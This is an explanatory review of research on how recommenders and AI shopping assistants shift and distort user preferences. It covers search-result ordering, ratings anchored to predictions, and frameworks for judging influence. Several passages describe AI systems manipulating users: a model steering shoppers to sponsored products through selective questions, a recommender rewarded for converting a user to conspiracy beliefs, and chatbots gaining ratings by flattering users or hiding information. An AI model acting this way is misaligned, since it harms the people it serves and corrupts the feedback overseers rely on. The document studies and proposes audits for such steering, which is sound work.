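Evaluative conditioning is a change in how much people like something after it has appeared together with things they already like or dislike. For example, a person might come to like an unfamiliar logo more after seeing it beside photographs of puppies. Hofmann, De Houwer and colleagues (2010), in *Evaluative conditioning in humans*, combined 214 studies and found an average effect of 0.52 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from about 0.47 to 0.58. The effect was larger when people had noticed which things appeared together. It was smaller when the item had later appeared without the thing it was paired with, as one would expect if exposure that breaks the correlation undoes the effect of pairing.

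Later research found smaller effects. *Evaluative conditioning interventions* (2025) combines 505 estimates from 23,845 people, in studies that used pairing to change existing attitudes or behaviour. The effect averaged 0.21 standard deviations and was weaker after a delay. There were signs that studies with null results had gone unpublished. The two averages aren't directly comparable, since it is presumably easier to give someone an opinion of an unknown logo than to change their opinion of a familiar food.

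*Incidental Attitude Formation via the Surveillance Task*, a replication by Moran, Hughes and colleagues, tested whether pairing an item with something pleasant or unpleasant changes how people feel about it when they don't notice the pairing. At twelve laboratories, 1,478 people watched a stream of pictures and words and pressed a key whenever a target appeared. In the stream, one unfamiliar Pokémon character appeared 20 times beside something pleasant, and another appeared 20 times beside something unpleasant. Which character was paired with pleasant things varied from person to person, so the items and the number of appearances stayed fixed and only the pairings changed.

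Afterwards, people chose between pairs of characters. The researchers first excluded the 9% who could describe both pairings, as in the original study. The remaining people preferred the character with pleasant company by 0.12 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.05 to 0.20). Under three stricter rules, which excluded between 28% and 49% of people, the effect was between 0.03 and 0.05 and no longer distinguishable from zero. But the four estimates didn't differ significantly. The original researchers also object that strict rules can exclude people who noticed nothing and guessed the pairing from which character they liked.

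People who noticed the pairings showed effects between 0.24 and 0.37. Noticing may have caused the preference, or people who paid more attention may have differed in other ways. Either way, pairing seems to have little influence on people who are unaware of it, which casts some doubt on the idea that a playlist could change people's tastes through pairings they never notice.

Pairing effects support the general claim that structure matters, but not the least-squares model of how it matters. In that model, features that appear together compete for credit, whereas in conditioning a well-liked feature makes its companion more attractive. Suppose someone already knows exactly how much they enjoy noise cancelling and then wears headphones that also have soft pads, which add nothing to their enjoyment. On average they will enjoy the headphones as much as they expected, so a least-squares learner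 would give the pads no credit. Under conditioning, they would come to like the pads too. Van Osselaer and Janiszewski found both kinds of learning, depending on whether people were trying to predict a benefit.

Conditioning experiments also use pictures and words more often than goods people use for months. *Evaluative Conditioning* (2023), a review of the field, lists the relevance of these effects to everyday life among the most important open questions.

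### The order of search results

Search engines provide the best-known evidence that order alone can change what people say they prefer. *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact* (Epstein and Robertson, 2015) reports five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. Placing search results that favoured one candidate at the top of the list moved voting preferences towards that candidate by 20% or more.

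Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017), in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, repeated the procedure with the 2015 British election. Participants read short, neutral biographies of David Cameron and Ed Miliband, said whom they would vote for, and then had up to 15 minutes to use an imitation search engine. Everyone could open the same 30 web pages, 15 favouring each candidate. One group saw the pages most favourable to Cameron first and those most favourable to Miliband last. A second group saw the reverse order, and a third saw pages that alternated between the two sides.

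Votes for the candidate the order favoured rose by 39.0%, close to the 37.1% in an earlier experiment. The increase is relative to the candidate's original votes, so if 100 of 200 people had supported the candidate before the search, about 139 would have afterwards, a gain of just under 20 percentage points.

The experiments also tested warnings. A banner saying that the results favoured one candidate reduced the shift to 22.1%, and adding a mark beside each result to show whom it favoured reduced it to 13.8%. People who saw these warnings spent more time on results lower down. Without a warning, people who noticed the bias moved further towards the favoured candidate than those who didn't, perhaps because they took the order as a sign of merit. Only alternating the results removed the effect completely, which is unsurprising because an alternating list doesn't favour anyone.

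Epstein and Li write in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* that researchers have fully or partly replicated the effect many times. Draws, Tintarev and colleagues, whose own results differed, also cite demonstrations of the effect for medical treatments and vaccination.

Everyone in these experiments could open the same pages, but they probably didn't read the same ones. The results came six to a screen, so someone who stopped after the first screen would have seen only pages that favoured one side. The order may have influenced people by affecting which arguments they read, and it may also have led them to give more weight to whatever they read first.

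Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (2021), in *This Is Not What We Ordered*, tried to separate these explanations. They gave people with mild opinions one page of ten search results on one of five debated topics, such as whether zoos should exist. Each page had equal numbers of results for and against, and the researchers varied only how strongly the order favoured one side. Most people changed their opinion somewhat after searching, but the order had no detectable effect on the size of the change.

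In a further, exploratory analysis, people tended to move towards the majority view among the results they opened. This suggests that order matters mainly when it changes what people read. But people chose which results to open, so someone already warming to zoos may have opened more pro-zoo articles. The reranking trials on social media also fit the explanation that order matters by changing what people read, because people rarely saw hostile posts that were moved far down their feeds.

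Many assistants don't show a ranked list. *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* describes experiments on the boxes that search engines put above their results to answer a question directly, and on an imitation of Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa. A user who hears one answer gets the selection and the wording together, and has no lower-ranked result to open if they are suspicious.

### Weighing structure against content

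The evidence for content comes from direct comparisons. On MovieLens, recommending a film had a larger effect than showing it. In the bookshop, persuasive text influenced far more people than putting the sponsored book first. Political chatbots also changed opinions mainly through wording.

These comparisons don't prove that content generally has a stronger effect than structure, because each tests one change to structure against one change to content, and there is no common unit for measuring the size of both. Listing a book first among five is a much milder change to structure than removing the other four. The researchers also told the chatbot to persuade as well as it could, and a slightly warmer description might have had no more effect than a better position on the screen.

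Short experiments are also more likely to detect effects of content than of structure. A reader can respond to a sentence immediately, but they learn about their tastes from pairings only over many experiences. The errors that Della Lena and colleagues describe persist because people fail to learn something, and a one-afternoon experiment can't distinguish people who will never learn it from people who haven't learned it yet. The laboratory experiments on repetition and pairing do involve many exposures, but to pictures and words, and they measure liking without giving people anything to consume.

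Structure and content are also hard to separate because people infer something from the fact that a system chose an item. The label "top picks" is content, but a place at the top of an unlabelled list works like content too if users believe that better items come first. Researchers can distinguish the two by randomizing the order and telling people so. The part of the effect that disappears came from what people inferred from the order, and the rest is due to the structure itself.

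That message can be accurate. In a large online experiment, Bohren, Hakimov and Santos-Pinto (2025, *Beyond the Stars*) found that ratings helped consumers when everyone agreed on which product was better, but not when tastes differed. When tastes differed, consumers were better off with recommendations from an algorithm or ratings filtered to suit them. Someone who expects to enjoy a film more because a good recommender suggested it may therefore be estimating their own taste more accurately than before.

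The two influences may also depend on each other. Suppose an assistant tells a customer that noise cancelling makes headphones comfortable, and then recommends only noise-cancelling pairs with soft pads. The customer finds every pair comfortable, so nothing in their experience contradicts the claim. If the assistant had also recommended a noise-cancelling pair with hard pads, the customer could have discovered the mistake within an hour. The structure of exposure would therefore determine how long an error created by its content lasted. None of these experiments tested this combination, although it may be the most realistic one for a shopping assistant, which controls both structure and content.

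The evidence suggests that content matters more than structure for a single choice made soon after a conversation, as long as the user can still see the alternatives. Structure has its clearest effects when it determines what people read or whether they see an option at all. The evidence doesn't yet show which matters more for the preferences people report after a year with the same assistant.

### An experiment that would separate them

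A decisive experiment would vary pairing and wording independently while people consumed something many times. Tea would be practical because it is cheap and can be blended from any combination of ingredients. The researchers would pick three unfamiliar ingredients and randomly assign them to the roles of A, B and C for each person.

Everyone would first drink one cup of each ingredient by itself. The cup with A would secretly contain a little sugar, so most people would start out overrating A. Without a shared starting error like this, people's mistakes would largely cancel out in the average.

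Over the next 24 days, everyone would drink one cup a day, on one of two schedules:

| | A and B together | A alone | B alone | Plain tea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated pairings | 12 cups | 0 | 0 | 12 cups |
| Separated pairings | 6 cups | 6 cups | 6 cups | 6 cups |

Both schedules contain A and B twelve times each, so they differ only in the pairings. Half the people on each schedule would get labels that only name the ingredients, and the other half would get labels of the same length that also praise A. The researchers would tell participants that the schedule was chosen at random, so that nobody took it as a recommendation.

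Straight after the last cup, and again after a month without the tea, people would predict how much they would enjoy A and B by themselves. They would then drink several cups of each ingredient alone and rate how much they enjoyed them. The cups would be unlabelled so that expectations didn't affect their enjoyment.

The theory of Della Lena and colleagues makes a precise prediction for the groups with neutral labels. Suppose the sugar leads people to overstate A's advantage over B by one point. On the correlated schedule, they would on average still overstate it by one point after 24 cups, because equal blends of A and B give them no information about the difference. On the separated schedule, the error would fall to a seventh of a point, because they would have drunk A alone seven times, only once with sugar.

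Other accounts predict different results:

| Account | Straight after the last cup | After a month's break | On unlabelled cups of one ingredient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from correlated experience | People on the correlated schedule overrate A compared with B; the others mostly don't | The same, apart from forgetting | No difference between schedules |
| Liking spreads through pairing | People on the correlated schedule rate A and B more alike than the others do | A smaller difference | Any difference fades as people drink each ingredient alone |
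| Persuasive wording | People who read praise rate A higher on both schedules | A much smaller difference | No difference between labels |
| Repetition changes taste | A and B both gain on C, whatever the schedule or label | Much the same | A and B are still ahead of C |

The first two accounts predict opposite results at the end of the 24 days. If people learn by dividing credit, the correlated schedule should preserve the gap between A and B, but if liking spreads, the schedule should narrow it. Both processes could occur at once and partly cancel out, so the researchers should also record how closely each person paid attention to the ingredients.

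If the effects of wording and pairing depend on each other, the effect of praising A should last longer on the correlated schedule, where people never drink A by itself and so can't check the claim. If content works independently of structure, praise should have the same effect on both schedules. If people on the two schedules still differed in how much they enjoyed the unlabelled cups after many tries, the pairings would have changed their tastes, which would contradict the learning theory.

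Two additions would answer questions that earlier experiments left open. Asking people about ingredient B right after they drink a cup containing only A would show whether they revise their opinion of an ingredient that wasn't in the cup, as least squares predicts but the delta rule doesn't. Telling another group that software picked each cup for them would show how much a recommendation adds when the tea, the schedule and the rest of the label stay the same.

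By the usual standards, the experiment would need about 800 people to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between the two schedules, which is about the average effect in the pairing interventions. It would need about 3,100 to detect a difference of that size in how well praise works on the two schedules, and each person would have to drink tea every day for nearly a month. Researchers could use fewer people if they added more sugar or made the praise stronger, but the experiment would then be less like what a real assistant does.

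## If reports can be moved, what can they be checked against?

The tea experiment would end with unlabelled cups so that labels couldn't affect people's ratings of the tea. Companies that run recommenders and assistants seldom have a check like this. They judge their systems by star ratings, satisfaction surveys and thumbs-up buttons, and people give this feedback after the system has chosen what they encountered and often told them what to expect. Someone whose assistant has only shown them noise-cancelling headphones may truthfully say they are very satisfied with the assistant, because they don't know what else it could have shown them.

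### Ratings that follow the prediction

Many recommenders display a predicted rating next to an item and later ask the user to rate it. In *Is seeing believing?* (2003), Cosley and colleagues tested whether the prediction affects the answer by asking people to re-rate films they had rated before. People who saw no prediction gave much the same ratings. When the researchers displayed a prediction one point above or below someone's original rating, the new rating tended to move toward the prediction. Konstan, one of the researchers, says in Innovations Report's *Good ratings gone bad* that a system that lies can gain some influence at first but loses trust over time.

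These people may have remembered the films only vaguely and relied on the prediction when rating them. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues avoided this problem by asking people for ratings straight after they had watched or read something. They presented three laboratory experiments in 2011 as *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects* and published them in a journal in 2013 as *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*.

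In one experiment, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom. Most of them also saw a number, which the researchers had made up and presented as the system's prediction of their rating. These are the average ratings out of five:

| When people saw the number | Number was 4.5 | Number was 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Before watching | 3.48 | 2.78 |
| After watching | 3.43 | 2.88 |
| Before watching, from a system "in its early stages of development" | 3.08 | 2.83 |

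People who saw no number gave the episode 3.22 on average.

A number shown after the episode moved ratings by 0.55 stars, which is not significantly less than the 0.70 stars for a number shown beforehand. A number shown afterward can't change how much someone enjoyed watching, so at least part of the effect is on what people say or how they remember the episode.

When the researchers described the system as unfinished, the effect fell to 0.25 stars and was no longer statistically significant. They conclude that people give more weight to a prediction they trust, rather than adjusting their ratings towards any number they see. The evidence for this is weak, because the drop of 0.45 stars has a standard error of about 0.35.

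The other two experiments used real predictions. For 197 people, a recommender picked a television show they hadn't seen, and the researchers showed its predicted rating unchanged, raised it by 1.5 stars, lowered it by 1.5 stars or hid it. Ratings ended up 0.52 stars higher with the raised prediction than with the lowered one. Unchanged predictions made no difference on average. Another 61 people rated jokes next to predictions that the researchers had shifted by up to 1.5 stars, and their ratings moved by about 0.35 stars for every star of shift. The effect varied widely between people, and a few people's ratings moved slightly away from the prediction.

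*Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2022) reviews the later experiments, which found similar effects for films and songs. When people named their own price for a song, up to 99 cents, each extra star in the predicted rating they saw raised their offer by almost 20%, even after they had listened to a sample.

Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, in *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, found that graphical displays distorted ratings less than numerical ones, but none of the designs they tested removed the effect. According to the 2022 review, a list of top recommendations without ratings had no detectable effect on how people rated the items, so it was the displayed rating that changed people's answers rather than the system's choice of item.

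This matters to companies because they use ratings to measure how accurate their predictions are. Suppose a listener would give a song three stars without seeing a prediction, but the recommender displays a prediction of four. If the rating moves 35% of the way toward the prediction, the listener reports 3.35 stars, and the company records an error of 0.65 stars instead of 1. At that rate, all the recommender's errors would look about a third smaller than they are. The recommender then trains on the distorted ratings.

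Researchers have hardly studied how long a displayed rating influences the ratings people give. On MovieLens, Aridor and colleagues found that recommendations barely changed the ratings people expected to give at their next visit, so the effect may depend on seeing the displayed rating at the time. But most services ask for a rating only once, so even a brief effect can permanently distort their records.

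### An honest answer to a narrow question

A company could try to avoid these distortions by relying on what customers tell an assistant in their own words. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) shows how an assistant can still get a misleading picture of someone who answers every question truthfully.

In Li's example, a shop sells two pairs of headphones, A and B. They differ in comfort and in a further feature, which could be sound quality, but have equally good batteries. Two simulated shoppers, here called Ana and Leo, have fixed priorities that add up to one:

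| | Sound quality | Comfort | Battery life | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headphones A (scores out of 10) | 9 | 4 | 6 | 103 |
| Headphones B (scores out of 10) | 4 | 10 | 6 | 114 |
| Ana's priorities | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.10 | |
| Leo's priorities | 0.22 | 0.68 | 0.10 | |

Li calculates what a pair is worth to a shopper by multiplying each score by the shopper's priority, adding the results, dividing by ten, and subtracting a small amount for the higher price. Ana gets 0.760 from A and 0.525 from B. Leo gets 0.530 from A and 0.801 from B.

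The assistant asks which matters more, comfort or battery life. Ana and Leo both truthfully say comfort. A recommender that began with no view about their priorities would now estimate those priorities at about 0.33 for sound quality, 0.50 for comfort and 0.17 for battery life. It would expect B to be worth about 0.71 and A about 0.60, so it would recommend B to both. This is right for Leo and wrong for Ana, but their transcripts are identical, so nobody could tell from them who got the wrong headphones. Asking whether sound quality or comfort matters more would have revealed the difference between them.

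Li then tested whether a commercial interest would lead a language model to ask such questions. The main test had 40 cases: 20 combinations of two products and a shopper, each run twice, once with each product sponsored. GPT-6-sol wrote the question in each case. A separate recommender saw the answer but didn't know which product was sponsored.

| Instruction to the model that asked the question | Recommender chose the sponsored product |
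|---|---|
| Ask about a useful trade-off | 40% |
| The platform benefits from one product, but stay helpful | 40% |
| Ask about the sponsored product's main strength and leave out its rival's | 70% |

The mild incentive changed none of the choices. In 39 of 40 cases, the model asked about both features that mattered. The directed question raised the number of sponsored choices by 12 out of 40 (30 percentage points), and the shopper got a worse product in all 12. The loss was about 0.18 in each of those cases, or an average of 0.055 across all 40 (95% confidence interval 0.029 to 0.083).

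Li also had another language model check 20 of the conversations in which the assistant asked directed questions. The model rated every recommendation as consistent with the shopper's answer, including five that left the shopper clearly worse off. It also rated all 20 questions as missing the important trade-off. An auditor would therefore learn more from checking what the assistant left out than from checking whether its recommendation followed from the answers.

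The shoppers and their priorities were invented, all the products followed one simple template, and only an explicit instruction to mislead had any effect, so the test is no evidence that real shopping assistants behave this way. It does show that an honest report and a reasonable recommendation can together hide a bad result, even when the shopper's tastes and self-knowledge don't change.

### Whose preferences count if they change?

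If a system changes what someone wants, even a complete and accurate report of their preferences may not settle whether the system served them well, because the answer may depend on whether it is judged by their earlier or later preferences. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* by extending the Markov decision process, the standard model of decisions over time. The standard model has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and a fixed reward function that gives the value of each step.

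The extended version, a dynamic reward Markov decision process, adds a set Θ of states the person can be in. Each state θ has its own reward function, R_θ, and the system's actions can move the person from one θ to another. The same action can therefore be good under one θ and bad under another. A state θ includes anything that affects how the person judges an action, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The model therefore treats a changed taste and a mistaken estimate of an unchanged taste the same way.

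In their main example, a system can show a man named Bob conspiracy content, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or leave him alone, which returns him to his natural state. By Bob's natural preferences, each round of conspiracy content is worth −100. By the preferences of a conspiracy theorist, it is worth +100. The table gives the total for three rounds of such content, counting each round in which the system leaves him alone as 0:

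| Preferences used to judge the system | Bob starts in his natural state | Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist |
|---|---|---|
| His initial preferences | −300 | +300 |
| His current preferences in each round | +100 | +300 |
| His final preferences | +300 | +300 |

A system that scores each round by the preferences Bob holds at the time will convert him, because the two rounds he enjoys outweigh the one he dislikes. This resembles a recommender trained on clicks over a long period. Scoring every round by his final preferences favours conversion even more, since the converted Bob also approves of the round that changed him. Carroll and colleagues compare this second standard to the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback, in which people rate a reply after reading it and the chatbot can earn better ratings by flattering them or hiding information.

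Initial preferences protect Bob only if he starts out uninterested in conspiracy theories. If he already believes them, the system will keep him that way, and will bring him back if he loses interest. Asking him again every few months wouldn't necessarily help, because he would repeat the preferences that the system had preserved.

Judging by initial preferences can also lead a system to change someone against their later wishes. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he became.

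Carroll and colleagues point out that the numbers in Bob's example could also fit a case where the influence looks good, such as a child who hates piano practice at first but might later be glad that a teacher insisted on it. Bob's natural preferences may seem obviously right, but we can't tell from the numbers alone whether someone is more like Bob or more like the child.

### Eight standards for judging a system

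Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible standards, including those in Bob's example:

| Standard | How it values the system's actions | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By the person's preferences at each moment | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | By their preferences at the end | Rewards any change that the changed person approves of |
| Initial reward | By their preferences at the start | Can lock preferences in, or make the person miserable later |
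| Natural-shifts reward | By the preferences they would have developed without the system | Gives no credit for helping people improve on those preferences |
| Constrained real-time reward | By current preferences, but only if these develop as they would have without the system | May allow the system to do almost nothing |
| Myopic reward | By current preferences, one step ahead | Still rewards clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
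| Privileged reward | By one set of preferences that someone has chosen as correct | Someone has to choose |
| ParetoUD | By every set of preferences the person could come to have | Often allows only inaction |

ParetoUD has two requirements. First, the system must be at least as good as no system according to every set of preferences the person could come to have. Second, among the policies that meet this requirement, the system must use one that can't be made better according to some of those sets of preferences without becoming worse according to others. An assistant that found the same headphones at a lower price would probably pass. In Bob's case, the only policy that passes is leaving him alone.

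Kanwal and Tran object that a standard this cautious would often recommend doing nothing. The standard also depends on knowing what would happen without the system, which is hard to define for someone who would otherwise use a different recommender. Carroll and colleagues suggest extra caution where nobody can specify that alternative. They assume that everyone's possible preferences are already known, so better surveys wouldn't resolve the disagreement between Bob's earlier and later selves.

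### What researchers can compare reports with

Researchers and companies can't observe every preference a person might have had, but they can compare a report with something less exposed to the system's influence. Each option depends on its own assumptions:

| Yardstick | What it assumes | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Reports from before exposure | People already knew what they wanted | They had a lot left to learn |
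| A control group with random exposure | The catalogue is a fair sample of what people might like | The company has filled it with one kind of item |
| The same question after a delay | Unwanted influence fades and real preferences last | A mistake lasts because nothing corrects it |
| The same question after disclosure | People can undo an influence once they know about it | They can't tell how much it affected them, or they resent it |
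| A limit on total influence | Someone can measure preferences and choose a baseline | Most of the change is useful learning |

A person's earlier report is a good baseline over short periods. In the television experiment, Adomavicius and colleagues collected people's ratings of familiar shows before displaying any predictions, so the predictions couldn't have distorted those ratings. Over three years of buying headphones, an earlier report is less useful, because a change may only mean that the person has learned something. The earlier report may also reflect the influence of whatever system the person used before.

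A control group accounts for changes that would have happened anyway. If only the displayed number differs between two groups, as in the sitcom experiment, the group without a number gives the better measure of how people liked the episode. The comparison is harder to interpret if, for three years, an assistant chooses one group's headphones and the other group gets random ones. The second group will probably know more about its own tastes, but it will also have had worse headphones. A difference between the groups shows that the assistant changed people's reports, but not which group's reports are more accurate. A random sample of a one-sided catalogue is also one-sided, as with the natural-shift baseline in the simulation of preference shifts.

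Waiting before asking people what they prefer helps identify influence that depends on having just read something, such as most of the effect of political chatbots. It does not correct errors caused by correlated exposure to different items, because those errors last until the person tries the items separately.

Disclosure gives people a chance to reconsider, but their second answer isn't neutral either. Some readers in the bookshop experiment gave up their sponsored books, perhaps out of resentment. Disclosure also can't help people judge an option they have never tried.

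### A budget for influence

Kanwal and Tran propose limiting how far a system may move people, instead of deciding which of their preferences is correct. They compare a person's expected preferences at time t under the system, E[θ(t)], with those under a baseline, E₀[θ(t)]. The gap between them is

Δ(t) = d(E[θ(t)], E₀[θ(t)])

where d is some measure of distance. The system must keep the sum of these gaps over the whole period below a budget, B, and each individual gap below a cap, δ. The baseline could be minimal intervention, or for an educational system it could be a human tutor.

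Suppose someone's fondness for ambient music would stay at 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1 without a music service, but the service raises it by 0.02 a month. Over the first five months, the gaps between the actual level and 0.50 are 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.10, which add up to 0.30. If the service then stops raising it but the fondness stays at 0.60, the gap adds another 0.10 each month, and a budget of 1 would run out after seven more months. The budget therefore counts how long a change lasts as well as how large it is.

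The formula has two weaknesses. Kanwal and Tran intend the cap to limit the speed of change, but it limits only the distance from the baseline at any one time. With a cap of 0.10, the service could raise the person's fondness from 0.50 to 0.60 in one month. To limit speed, the cap would have to apply to the change in the gap from one month to the next. The formula also compares averages. If a service had an equal chance of moving someone to 0.10 or to 0.90, their expected fondness would still be 0.50, so the measured influence would be zero. Comparing the full range of outcomes would fix this.

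More basically, nobody can observe θ directly. Kanwal and Tran would infer it from behaviour, feedback and language, which the system may have influenced. A budget also counts good and bad changes equally. An assistant that helped someone discover they had always undervalued soft pads would use up as much of the budget as one that misled them into an equally large change.

Kanwal and Tran therefore add other requirements. One is that a system shouldn't increase people's factual errors about things that affect their preferences. Another is that people should endorse the outcome by the preferences they have at the end. By itself, this requirement would allow converting Bob, so the budget is needed to stop a system from passing by changing the person who judges it. Kanwal and Tran present the requirements as a starting point and don't say how large the budget should be.

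### The case for helping people form preferences

These standards treat the system's influence mainly as a source of error. Saracay and colleagues argue that assistants should influence what people report, because many users have no settled preference to protect. If a novice hiker doesn't know that boots come in different widths and the assistant avoids the subject, the hiker will give a worse report and probably end up with worse boots.

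In CoPref, their model of such users, a question is enough to bring out some preferences, while others require examples or an explanation. Their benchmark, CoShop, covers films, books and clothes, with 100 simulated users in each category and up to five turns of conversation. An assistant succeeds only if the user picks the target item, so it has to find the item and help the user recognise it.

None of the five models tested in early 2026 succeeded more than 56% of the time in any category. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 57.0% of cases on average when asking a question was enough for every feature, but in only 27.7% when some features required examples or explanations. It often stopped talking early and concentrated on searching, ending 37% of conversations after two turns. GPT-4.1-mini, an older and smaller model, talked for longer, showed more examples, and averaged 36%. None of the models gave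 technical explanations unprompted, so users never formed preferences that depended on them.

When the researchers replaced GPT-4.1-mini's descriptions of items with complete ones from the catalogue, its success rate rose from 36% to 46%, and the share of relevant features on which users had formed a preference rose from 44% to 61%. Newer models may do better without this help, but the result supports the argument that assistants can fail people by telling them too little.

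The benchmark can't show whether the preferences people form are their own. Each simulated user has a fixed target item, and any preference they form automatically matches it, so an assistant can leave them uninformed but can't talk them into wanting the wrong thing. With real people, the same explanation of a fabric could inform one customer and mislead another.

The targets are items that real people bought from H&M or rated at least four stars on MovieLens or Goodreads, which creates a further problem. MovieLens displays predicted ratings, and these may be part of the reason some films received four stars. Adomavicius and colleagues warn about the same problem in data that companies use to train recommenders. Some of the right answers in a benchmark for helping people discover what they want may therefore reflect an earlier system's influence.

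### Telling help from steering

An assistant can use the same methods to help users and to steer them. If it explains boot lug depth to a hiker, it is teaching the hiker something useful. If it does so only when the boots it is promoting have deep lugs, it is also steering the hiker.

Li's experiment suggests a way to detect this without knowing what the hiker really wants. An auditor could keep the customer and the catalogue the same and change only which product earns the seller more. If the assistant then asks different questions or mentions different features, the customer's needs can't be the reason. The auditor would have to repeat each conversation many times, because language models vary their wording even when the incentive stays the same. The auditor would also need the company's permission to change the incentive. The test would miss an assistant that pushed customers towards expensive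 products whoever made them, unless the auditor varied that incentive too. It would be hard to apply to a system trained for engagement, which has no sponsor to swap, so the auditor would need a second version trained without the engagement reward.

Another approach is to accept a change only if the person approves of it both before and after. Most hikers would agree to hear about boot widths and would be glad afterwards that they had. Bob would refuse the conspiracy content beforehand, so his later approval wouldn't be enough. This test uses the idea behind ParetoUD but consults only two sets of preferences, so it is easier to use and less strict. It would also reject some changes that people come to value, such as the child's piano lessons.

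People don't have to rely on either test when they can try the options themselves. A hiker who has just learned about boot widths can walk around the shop in a narrow boot and a wide one. If the wide one hurts, the assistant's explanation won't change that. People can't make a similar comparison for a political opinion, or for a chatbot companion they have talked to every day for a year.
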